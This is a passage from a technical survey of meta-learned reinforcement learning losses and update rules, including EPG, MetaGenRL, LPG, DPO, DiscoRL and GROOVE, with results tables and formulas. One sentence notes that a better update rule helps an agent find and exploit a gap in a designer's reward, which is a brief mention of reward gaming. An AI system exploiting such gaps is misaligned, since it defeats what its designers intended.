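$$\nabla_\theta L_\eta=\frac{\partial L_\eta}{\partial\pi}\;\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The score function is multiplied by a single number. This loss can weight each action by its circumstances, but it could not send the lever-pulling agent from A to B. In an appendix, Bechtle and colleagues report that the loss works better when it receives the mean and spread of the policy's distribution instead of the probability. The loss can then change the mean and spread independently, which a reward cannot do after a single action.

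They tested the method on a two-link arm that reaches for a target and an ant that runs to one. Over ten tasks with each robot, agents trained with the learned loss reached 80 per cent of task performance with, on average, a fifth of the samples that PPO needed, not counting the samples used to train the loss. The same loss also worked for policies with different numbers of layers. In a simpler test, with a point moving on a plane, a loss trained on goals to the right also worked for goals to the left. The outer loop in that test differentiated through a learned model of the environment, but new agents could use the trained loss without the model.

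The outer objective can also contain information that later agents will not have. In one experiment, a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back away from the goal to gain speed. Bechtle and colleagues rewarded intermediate positions while training the loss. New agents trained with that loss reached the goal within a few updates, without the intermediate rewards. A loss trained without the intermediate goals failed, as did iLQR, a standard trajectory-planning method. The exploration therefore came from a person's knowledge of how to solve the task, which was encoded in the loss during training.

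### MetaGenRL

In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for a loss that would work for robots it had never trained. Their method, MetaGenRL, shares one loss among 20 agents, each with its own policy, environment and store of past experience. Each agent also has a *critic* $Q(s,a)$, a network that learns from the objective reward to estimate the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. After a policy update with the shared loss, the outer loop follows

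$$\nabla_\eta\,Q\big(s,\pi_{\theta'}(s)\big)$$

The critic's slope shows how a small change in the action would change the expected return, and the chain rule propagates this back through the policy update to the loss. Because the critic evaluates the new policy, the agent can reuse old experience instead of running a new episode. Meta-training took 600,000 steps per agent, or 12 million in total.

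The loss is a small recurrent network that processes an episode backwards, so that it can relate each action to what happened afterwards. At each step, it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and the critic's estimates for the current and next states, but no observations. It applies the same small network to each component of the action and averages the results, so it can train robots with any number of joints. It cannot copy the critic's gradient, because it receives the critic's estimates as plain numbers.

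A new agent starts with a random policy and critic, and trains for a million steps with the loss frozen. Unlike EPG agents on most of their tasks, it still needs the objective reward as an input to the loss and to train its critic. The table gives average final returns. Asterisks mark environments not used in meta-training.

| Method | Meta-trained on | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
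| MetaGenRL | HalfCheetah, Hopper | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18* |
| MetaGenRL | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,552 | 2,363* | 258 |
| MetaGenRL | Hopper, Lunar Lander | 4,160* | 2,966 | 146 |
| EPG | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | −701 | 8* | −707 |
| RL² | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,218 | 5* | 283 |
| Basic policy gradient | – | 38 | 565 | 120 |
| PPO | – | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| TD3 | – | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

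On unfamiliar robots, the learned loss outperformed PPO with HalfCheetah and Hopper but did much worse with Lunar Lander. TD3, whose policy follows the critic's gradient directly, performed much better with HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah agents did better with the loss learned without HalfCheetah than with the two learned with it. This suggests that the loss contains little information about particular robots, though variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

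The very poor scores that Kirsch and colleagues report for EPG may partly reflect a mismatch in training length. They allowed EPG up to a billion steps of meta-training, but evolved its loss over lifetimes of about 8,200 steps and then used it to train new agents for a million steps. Houthooft and colleagues had already found that performance collapses when training runs much longer than it did during evolution.

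MetaGenRL had a related problem. On Lunar Lander, some new agents took a long time to start learning. The agents used in meta-training had mastered the task early, and further meta-training on these skilled agents made the loss worse for new ones. Kirsch and colleagues suggest keeping some older policies in the population or stopping meta-training earlier.

### Freedom and generality

The three methods differ in how much their designers fixed by hand.

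| | EPG | ML³ | MetaGenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations as input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward as input for new agents | Only where observations do not identify the task | Not among the listed inputs | Yes, with value estimates |
| Can train robots with other numbers of joints | No | No | Yes |
| Most distant transfer tested | Targets on the opposite side | Targets on the opposite side | Different robots |

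A loss that takes observations as input can encode facts about one family of tasks, such as that a hopper should always move forwards. Agents trained with it learn those tasks quickly and may not need a reward. MetaGenRL's loss cannot encode such facts, so it depends on the reward.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the danger with two levers. If the first lever pays much more in every training task, an unrestricted learning algorithm will learn to pull it regardless of the rewards the agent receives. This is optimal during training but fails once the levers are swapped. An algorithm that treats all actions alike cannot tell the levers apart in advance, so it has to learn from the rewards. The loss that sends an agent from A to B has the same problem, because it depends on which lever is which. Kirsch,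 Flennerhag and colleagues built this symmetry into a recurrent learner similar to RL², which then performed better with shuffled observations and actions and on substantially different tasks.

Their experiment supports the idea that structure makes learned algorithms more general, but it involved a different kind of learner. The ablations of the losses themselves provide less evidence for it. Without any value estimates, MetaGenRL's loss produced no meaningful learning in new agents. It still worked without the estimate for the next state, and without the time, though meta-training on HalfCheetah was then slower. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber did not test a version with observations, so they did not show that leaving them out makes the loss general. Meta-training became unstable with fewer than 20 agents. Using four environments instead of two did not significantly improve the results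 and sometimes made them worse, possibly because a loss without observations cannot adapt to each environment.

EPG has even fewer ablations. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how much performance would drop if the loss were just a sum of learned rewards with an adjustable discount, and whether EPG would learn at all without starting from PPO. Neither version of the paper answers the first question, which matters most here because the answer would show how much of EPG's success depends on the extra freedom of a loss.

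### What replaced them

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported in 2022 that attempts to learn reinforcement learning algorithms with little built-in structure had still not outperformed hand-designed ones. In its method, the outer loop learns only the *drift function*, a much smaller part of the loss that penalises moving the policy too far in one update. PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that have theoretical guarantees and differ mainly in this function.

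Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the guarantees require the penalty never to be negative, and both the penalty and its slope to be zero when the policy has not changed. The network meets these conditions by construction. Its inputs depend only on an action's advantage and how much the update changes that action's probability, so, like MetaGenRL's loss, it receives no observations. The learned penalty was simple enough for the researchers to analyse and rewrite as a formula.

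*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) and *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) extend the outer loop to learn whole update rules, including what the agent predicts.

Language models now also write losses as program code. Goldie and colleagues found that these models can discover effective algorithms from few trials if they start from a good one. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit five parts of standard algorithms, including the losses for the policy and the critic. The average return rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32 to 84 per cent depending on the algorithm. The median gain was only 2.6 per cent when the search started from strong open-source code. Some of the largest gains also varied widely between runs.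 On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the return rose 141-fold, but three runs of the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

These programs are readable, unlike a neural-network loss. In 16 of 17 searches that started from the algorithm SAC, the winning program had a critic loss that limits the influence of large errors. The exception was the search on the ant, which raised the return by only 1.4 per cent. Li and colleagues saw from the code that this search had barely changed the original algorithm, so they restarted it from a stronger version. The new search improved on that version by 27 per cent.

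## Discovered update rules

When Kirsch and colleagues removed the value estimates from MetaGenRL's loss, new agents learned nothing useful. Those estimates came from a critic, and people had chosen what it should predict and how it should learn. A critic learns to predict the return, usually by *temporal-difference learning*. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent moves its estimate $V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. Using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. It carries information about a distant reward back from state to state, so the agent can learn from short stretches of experience.

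In 2020, Oh and colleagues used the outer loop to learn both what an agent should predict and how those predictions should change its policy. The agent's predictions are a vector of 30 numbers in every state, with no meaning assigned in advance. Learning both is harder than learning a loss for the policy alone, because the vector affects behaviour only if the update rule uses it, and using it helps only once it contains something informative.

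### Learned Policy Gradient

The method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), updates the agent after every 20 steps of experience. The agent's network produces a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and the prediction vector $y_\theta(s)$, whose entries are positive and add up to 1. The update rule is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with parameters $\eta$. It processes the 20 steps from last to first, so its memory at each step summarises what happened afterwards. At each step it receives the agent's predictions for the present state and the next one, the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, the reward, the discount factor and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. For step $t$ it outputs a number $\hat\pi_t$ and a target vector $\hat y_t$, and the agent changes its parameters in the direction

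$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s_t)\,\|\,\hat y_t)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term pulls the agent's predictions towards their targets. The weight $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of this pull.

In the first term, $\hat\pi_t$ replaces the return. The policy still moves along the score function of the action taken, so LPG could not send the lever-pulling agent from A to B. LPG has more freedom in what it predicts. Suppose a reward arrives 100 steps after the action that earned it. A 20-step window around that action contains no reward, so the rule can credit the action only if $y_\theta(s_{t+1})$ already differs in states that lead to the reward. A value function would provide such a signal, but the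 outer loop may learn a different one. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) gives the frequency of visits to a state as another quantity the vector could encode.

Like MetaGenRL's loss, the rule does not receive observations, and it receives only the probability of the chosen action from the policy. It can therefore train agents with any kind of observation and any number of actions.

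The outer objective is the expected objective return at the end of the agent's lifetime. Oh and colleagues ran 960 lifetimes in parallel and differentiated through five agent updates at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did for lifetime rewards. Oh and colleagues calculated the outer gradient with A2C, using its critic to reduce noise, but never gave the critic's estimates to the learned rule.

Meta-training tended to be very unstable without either of two measures. First, the researchers added terms to the outer objective that discourage overconfident policies and predictions and keep $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$ small. Second, they used a separate search to choose the step size and $\alpha_y$ for each environment during meta-training. If the step size is too large in one environment and too small in another, the rule should shrink $\hat\pi$ in the first and enlarge it in the second, but it cannot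 distinguish the two cases. On a new task, a person has to choose the step size and $\alpha_y$ by hand.

### What LPG's predictions came to resemble

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments. Ten are grids with objects to collect, and five are chains in which the first action usually determines whether the agent receives 1 or −1 many steps later. On most of the 15, new agents learned better with LPG than with A2C. The outer loop had optimised the rule for these same environments, so the result is evidence of specialisation, not of a better general algorithm. A variant with a conventional value function in place of $y$ did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, which suggests that the gain came from the learned predictions.

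To find out what the vector contained, the researchers gave an agent a fixed policy in an unfamiliar grid and let LPG update only its predictions. Some of the vector's 30 numbers became large near objects with positive rewards, then in the surrounding cells, much as values spread in temporal-difference learning.

They also trained a small network to recover the true values from $y$. At the agent's own discount factor of 0.995, the recovered values were almost as accurate as those from a standard value-learning method. The vector also contained good information about values at discount factors down to 0.9, which the standard method's single number did not. The comparison favours LPG because its vector has thirty numbers, which can hold more information than one. The result shows only that the vector contains this information, not that the rule uses it.

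Temporal-difference learning provably converges when the agent stores a separate value for every state. LPG's predictions have no such guarantee and could cycle or diverge, because the outer loop selects only for return. In tests on 128 grids, however, two randomly initialised sets of predictions converged to almost the same vectors.

### LPG on Atari

Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than the toy environments. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 games. LPG performed worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and converged too early to a poor policy on Yars' Revenge.

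Most of the learning procedure came from the toy environments, but Atari had some influence on the rule. The researchers selected the final version and its settings by their performance on Breakout and Boxing, and added a baseline to the policy update because it slightly improved Atari scores.

The number of games with superhuman scores rose as Oh and colleagues added training environments, especially the chains with delayed rewards. They concluded that a larger set of environments might produce a general-purpose algorithm.

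### Discovered Policy Optimisation

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes the opposite strategy. Its outer loop learns only the drift function, the penalty on large policy changes, and leaves the rest of the algorithm as people designed it. Let $\rho$ be the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's, and let $A$ be the action's advantage. The agent increases the average of

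$$\rho A-f(\rho,A)$$

where $f$ is the drift function. According to *Mirror Learning* (2022), which introduced this family of algorithms, increasing the penalised objective is enough to guarantee a better policy. With a valid drift function, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible. The theory assumes exact optimisation, whereas a neural-network agent takes a few gradient steps on sampled data. PPO belongs to the same family, so the guarantee also cannot explain why a learned drift function would outperform PPO's, which is

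$$f_{\text{PPO}}(\rho,A)=\max\big(0,\;[\rho-\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)]\,A\big)$$

Clipping keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If a good action's probability has risen by more than the limit, the penalty cancels any further gain.

The researchers replaced this function with a small neural network that starts close to it, then improved the network with evolution strategies. In each of 672 rounds, they tested 32 variations of it by training agents on a single simulated robot, the ant, for 30 million steps and measuring the final return. The search took two days on four graphics processors.

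The resulting algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), outperformed PPO on most of the other robots in the simulator, using settings people had chosen for PPO. A version trained from scratch on several robots did much worse. It had learned a limit like PPO's, but only for actions with a negative advantage.

The learned function depends on only two numbers, so the researchers could plot it in full. They found two consistent patterns and wrote them as a formula, which they called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

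$$f(\rho,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;(\rho-1)A-2\tanh\tfrac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\big)&A\ge0\\[4pt]\max\big(0,\;A\log\rho-0.6\tanh\tfrac{A\log\rho}{0.6}\big)&A<0\end{cases}$$

The derivative of $\rho A-f$ with respect to $\rho$ measures how strongly the update pushes an action's probability up (if positive) or down (if negative). The table compares this derivative for PPO, with $\epsilon=0.2$, and DPO.

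| Advantage $A$ | Probability ratio $\rho$ | Pressure in PPO | Pressure in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

For good actions, DPO replaces PPO's sudden cut-off with a gradual decline. It keeps raising the probability of an action with an ordinary advantage well past PPO's limit, but largely ignores very large advantages, which may come from errors in the critic. For bad actions, PPO stops lowering the probability at its limit, while DPO raises it again once it has fallen too far, to about 56 per cent of its old value when the advantage is −1. This prevents the agent from abandoning an action after a few poor results. On the ant, policies trained with LPO or DPO stayed more random than PPO's throughout training, although neither method adds an explicit bonus for randomness.

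DPO matched LPO's performance, so the two patterns account for most of what the network had learned. A researcher can add the formula to an existing PPO program in a few lines. However, the search may have adapted the function to details of the PPO program it ran on, whose designers favoured speed over efficient use of experience.

### DiscoRL's agents and meta-network

DiscoRL returns to LPG's broader search, with more predictions and far more demanding environments. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature* under the title *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Each agent has five outputs:

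- a policy $\pi(s)$;
- a prediction vector $y(s)$ for the current observation;
- a prediction vector $z(s,a)$ for each available action;
- an ordinary action value $q(s,a)$;
- an auxiliary prediction $p(s,a)$ about the policy.

Only $y$ and $z$ have no meaning assigned in advance. The update rule is again an LSTM that runs backwards over a short stretch of experience. This *meta-network* receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and the episode endings, and produces target distributions $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent then reduces the loss

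$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

where $D$ is a divergence of the Kullback–Leibler type and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. The meta-network is small by current standards. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, a conversion of the published weights to another programming library, gives its size as 754,778 parameters.

The target $\hat\pi$ assigns a probability to every action, so the policy no longer has to move along the score function of the action taken. If the lever-pulling agent pulls A and the target puts all the probability on B, the usual divergence produces the same update towards B as the loss $-\log\pi(B)$ did. Such an update may be justified, because $q$ and $z$ contain predictions about levers the agent did not pull.

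DiscoRL's agents learn a conventional value function alongside the new predictions, whereas LPG's rule did not use one. DiscoRL's results therefore show that combining the two works well, but not that learned predictions can replace value functions at this scale.

### The population and the outer gradient

Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn almost nothing. The outer loop measures how the agents perform after their updates and adjusts the meta-network along a meta-gradient. It calculates this gradient by applying the chain rule from LIRPG through a window of several updates, then averages over the population of agents and their environments, which favours changes that help agents in general.

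DiscoRL's agents trained for lifetimes of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before being replaced, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), which reused the procedure on a much smaller scale. Replacing agents at different times keeps beginners in the population. This should reduce the problem MetaGenRL had on Lunar Lander, where continued meta-training on skilled agents made the learned loss worse for new ones. *GREMLIN* also used about a fifth of all experience for separate episodes that only scored the updated agents, so that an update was not judged by the same lucky episode that caused it.

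Differentiating through the updates of large agents takes a lot of memory, because the standard method runs a second backward pass over the one in each update and stores the intermediate results of both. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) uses the symmetry of the Hessian to replace one of these backward passes with a forward calculation. In a representative test, this reduced the memory for intermediate results by up to 95 per cent and the running time by 25 per cent. The method makes longer windows practical, but it computes the same gradient, so any window that is still too short remains biased.

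### Disco57 and Disco103

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 three-dimensional tasks). The discovery runs were much larger than LPG's.

| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 15 | 57 | 103 |
| Parallel agents | 960 | 128 | 206 |
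| Processor cores | 16 (TPUv2) | 1,024 (TPUv3) | 2,048 (TPUv3) |
| Hours | 24 | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | 384 | 65,536 | 122,880 |

New agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article. This measure averages the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few games with enormous scores. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. The result was higher than any published hand-designed rule's, including MuZero's, and DiscoRL also needed less running time than MuZero.

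The agents in this test started from scratch, but the outer loop had tuned their learning rule on the same 57 games, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence of how general the rule is.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen | Unseen; better than published methods | Used for discovery; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Used for discovery; better than Disco57 |
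| Crafter (survival game) | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Unseen; third place on the 2021 competition leaderboard | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero's record |

The NetHack agent reached third place without extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game. The wider training set improved the rule elsewhere without weakening it on Atari, where the two rules performed about equally well. Oh and colleagues also found that the rules worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used for discovery. Independent tests of Disco103 with small agents have given more mixed results, as have the tests with several learners in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*.

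Performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with the total experience. Disco103 had both more environments and nearly twice as many core-hours as Disco57, so comparing the two does not separate these causes. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are also partly due to specialisation. The improvements on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are stronger evidence that variety helps, since neither rule was trained on them.

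The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps in total. This equals three ordinary 200-million-step training runs on each game. A person developing an algorithm by trial and error could easily use more, but the figure covers one successful discovery run and excludes the experiments that led to DiscoRL's design.

### What DiscoRL's predictions signal

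LPG's predictions mostly resembled values at several time horizons. DiscoRL's agents already had a value function, so predictions were more useful to the outer loop if they captured information that values leave out. The discovered predictions often rise sharply just before important events, such as a large reward. They also contain information about how random the agent's policy will be in the near future. Oh and colleagues describe both as signals about events on moderate time scales.

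The predictions also respond to different parts of the screen than the policy and the value do, so they are unlikely to be mere copies of either.

Another test examined whether the rule uses the predictions. When the researchers altered the predictions for later steps, the targets for the current step changed substantially. The meta-network had therefore developed its own form of bootstrapping, in which predictions about later states help train predictions about earlier ones. This is stronger evidence than LPG's value-recovery test, which showed only what information the vector contained. But nobody has yet worked out what each prediction means or written the rule as a formula, as researchers did with LPO.

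### What people still designed

DiscoRL's outer loop learned how to compute the targets, within a framework that researchers designed. They chose the agents' networks and five outputs, the divergences used to train outputs towards targets, how $q$ and $p$ are trained, and the whole procedure for improving the meta-network. They also chose the training environments. In the LPG paper, Oh and colleagues predicted that choosing environments would become the researcher's main task, and warned that a discovered rule might pick up unintended biases from them. DiscoRL's environments are nearly all games or game-like tasks with a fixed list of actions, so its results provide little evidence about robots that need continuous control.

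The outer objective was still the environments' own rewards. In Atari, for example, the outer loop favoured rules that led agents to higher game scores. New agents also need those rewards, because the meta-network calculates its targets from them. If a designer's reward has a gap, like the one that sends Sorg's car onto the hard shoulder, a better update rule will help the agent find and exploit it sooner.

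A more recent rule, DUOS, illustrates how much a discovered rule can depend on the outer objective. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) discovered it for games in which both players learn. DUOS trains an agent from its own experience and payoffs, without access to the opponent's policy or learning method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0.

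In a tournament across several games, DUOS had the highest average score, both overall and when agents played against copies of themselves. The outer objective for most opponents was the agent's own payoff over its lifetime, but for games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of the two payoffs. Exploiting a cooperative copy then scores 2.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so the outer objective itself favours cooperation between copies.

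## How well learned rules work on tasks they were not trained on

Papers on learned rules use the word *transfer* for four different changes: a new task of the same kind, such as a grid world with its objects in new places; a new kind of task, such as an Atari game after discovery in grid worlds; an agent with a different network; and a longer training run than any used in discovery. Success with one change does not imply success with the others. With Evolved Policy Gradients, for example, new agents learned to reach targets on the opposite side from those used in evolution, but performance collapsed when they trained for much longer than agents had during evolution.

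Many experiments change several things at once. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used rules discovered in grid worlds to train agents on Atari, which changed both the kind of task and the agent's network. The table shows what each study varied.

| Study | New tasks of the same kind | New kinds of task | New networks | Longer training |
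|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Grid worlds | MinAtar, Atari | Only together with new tasks | Not separately |
| *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | Grid worlds | Mazes, games, robots | Not separately | Yes |
| Goldie and colleagues | No | Games, robots, pole balancing | Only for LPG | Only together with new tasks |
| *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* | No | Five control tasks, some close to the training tasks | No | No |
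| Gaspard | Four generated games | Six human-designed tasks | No | Yes, up to four times |
| *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* | No | Tasks with a learning partner | Only together with new tasks | No |

### One rule on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Gaspard's experiment gives the clearest comparison between new tasks of the kind a rule was trained on and new kinds of task. Gaspard repeated DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 games built from random neural networks. In each game, one network computes the next state from the current state and action. The reward combines a random score for the state reached with a penalty for departing from a randomly generated strategy. Gaspard then froze the resulting rule, GREMLIN, and used it to train new agents with the same small network design.

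On four unused games from the same generator, these agents closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. On six human-designed tasks, GREMLIN closed only 19 to 65 per cent of the gap between the untrained rule it had started from and DQN. Longer training does not seem to have caused the difference. Test agents trained for 4 million steps, four times the longest lifetime in discovery, and on Acrobot most of them learned to reach the goal only after the first 500,000 steps. Gaspard points out that the generated games give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps, so they may rarely require planning far ahead.

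The same experiment tested Disco103 with small agents. The table gives mean returns over five agents.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q\*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

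The four Atari games in the table were among those used to discover Disco103, but the agents in that discovery run processed the screen with a convolutional network and trained for at least 20 million steps. Gaspard's agents processed the console's 128 bytes of memory with a small dense network and trained for 4 million steps. With this setup, Disco103 did hardly better than an untrained rule on Breakout, but scored twice as much as DQN on Q\*bert. A rule can therefore fail on a game it was trained on when the agent and the length of training change. A different learning rate might have helped, since Gaspard used the same one for all the learned rules.

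### Choosing the training tasks

Before DiscoRL, the LPG experiments had suggested that more training environments improve transfer, but they compared only three sets, which differed in the type of environment as well as the number. To test the effect of number separately, Jackson and colleagues drew sets of random grid worlds, varying how many were in each set. They discovered an LPG rule on each set and tested the rules on four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games. Larger sets gave better results overall, and the trend was significant on three of the four games. But five hand-designed grids that emphasised chance and delayed rewards worked better than 64 random ones.

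To find such informative grids automatically, they defined the *algorithmic regret* of a grid $\phi$ as

$$\text{Regret}(\phi)=V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\eta)$$

where $V_\phi(\text{A2C})$ is the final return of an agent trained there with A2C, and $V_\phi(\eta)$ is the final return of an agent trained with the learned rule. A high value marks a grid that an existing algorithm can learn and the new rule cannot. Their method, GROOVE, returns to high-regret grids during discovery. Replacing A2C's return with the best possible return gave worse transfer on all four MinAtar games, probably because it favoured grids that are hard for any learner.

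GROOVE's rule scored higher than LPG's on 39 of 57 Atari games and lower on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. Both rules scored well below the best hand-designed algorithms. Using A2C as the reference also limits what the outer loop can learn, because a grid where A2C fails has little or no regret, even if a better rule could succeed there. Gaspard's selection of games has a similar bias, because it kept only games in which a version of DQN outperformed simple action patterns.

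### Adding a training clock

LPG's inputs do not include the length of training, so its rule has to suit both short and long runs. An agent can explore more at the start of a long run, but the same amount of exploration would use up most of a short one. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* adds two inputs to LPG: the fraction of training completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total training length, $N$.

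With these inputs, agents reached higher final returns than with plain LPG at every training length tested, on new grid worlds and on Minigrid's maze-like tasks. On a grid with rare rewards, they reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps. Their policies also stayed random for longer when the run was longer. Giving plain LPG an ordinary learning-rate schedule made no significant difference, so the gain did not come simply from smaller updates towards the end.

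The result depended on how the researchers estimated the outer gradient. Evolution strategies produced a rule that adapted to the length of training. Truncated meta-gradients produced a rule whose updates changed as training progressed, but on nearly the same schedule for short and long runs, and final returns were lower. Short-horizon bias would produce this pattern.

The researchers also added $n/N$ to the drift function of LPO. They discovered this version on a single game, MinAtar's Space Invaders, but it outperformed PPO and the original LPO on a wide range of other games and simulated robots, with three runs on each. Early in training, it behaves much like the original LPO and encourages exploration. By the end, it lets the probability of bad actions fall freely and lowers the probability of good actions when it has risen too far, so the agent becomes more cautious.

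Using the clock requires fixing the length of training in advance. If training continues past that point, $n/N$ exceeds 1, which never happened during discovery.

### Neural, distilled and written rules

These studies changed the training tasks or the rule's inputs. Goldie and colleagues instead compared five ways of producing a rule.

| Method | How it works | Performance on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
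| Black-box learning | The outer loop trains a neural network | Often weaker than on the training tasks, but the only method to make good use of many inputs |
| Same-size distillation | A second network of equal size learns to reproduce the first one's outputs | Often slightly better than the original |
| Smaller distillation | The same, with layers half as wide | Sometimes better, sometimes worse |
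| Symbolic distillation | A search finds a formula with similar outputs | Similar for the drift function, poor with eight or more inputs |
| Language-model proposal | OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites a hand-designed rule and receives a score for each version | Best for simple components, poor for the feed-forward version of OPEN |

Goldie and colleagues applied these methods to LPO's drift function and to learned optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter changes. One of these, OPEN, also receives information such as how far training has progressed. They discovered the rules on either a simulated ant or four MinAtar games, then tested them on those tasks, three other robots, pole balancing and the survival game Craftax-Classic. For LPG, they compared only black-box learning and distillation, discovering the rules in grid worlds and testing them on MinAtar. They ran 16 agents per test but discovered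 each rule only once, so their error bars do not show how much the results would vary between discovery runs.

For the drift function, the language model's proposals were the worst on the training tasks and the best on new ones. The function it wrote for the ant is

$$f(\rho,A)=\begin{cases}|A|\,(\log\rho-\epsilon)^2&A>0,\ \log\rho>\epsilon\\|A|\,(\log\rho+\epsilon)^2&A<0,\ \log\rho<-\epsilon\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

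where the symbols have the same meaning as in PPO's drift function and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. In the conversation that Goldie and colleagues published, this was the model's first proposal that ran without an error. It raised the training score only from PPO's 0.970 to 0.975. Its good transfer therefore owes a lot to PPO, which people had already tested on many kinds of task.

Because the rule is a short formula, its effects are easy to calculate. The derivative of $\rho A-f$ stays positive for good actions at any ratio, so the penalty slows the rise in their probability but never stops it. For bad actions, the derivative changes sign once the probability has fallen to about 60 per cent of its old value, and the update then raises the probability again. DPO behaves the same way in both cases. The function written for MinAtar instead multiplies a non-negative quantity by the advantage and replaces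 negative results with zero, so it puts no limit on how far an update can lower the probability of a bad action. This looks like a side effect of the step that keeps the penalty non-negative. In a neural network, the same flaw would be visible only in plots or tests.

The language model's version of a simple optimiser also performed best, both on the training tasks and on new ones. However, it used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned separately for each test environment, from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. The tuning gave it information about the test tasks that the neural optimisers did not have. With a recurrent version of OPEN, the language model started from the standard optimiser Adam and produced a very similar optimiser, which again transferred better than the neural network.

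Goldie and colleagues recommend language models for components with a few easily understood inputs, if there is a good rule to start from and the user can tune settings on the new task. They recommend black-box learning for components with many inputs. They also suggest copying most black-box rules, but not those that run over very long sequences, into a network of the same size. This copying needs no further experience from the environment.

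### Update rules evolved as code

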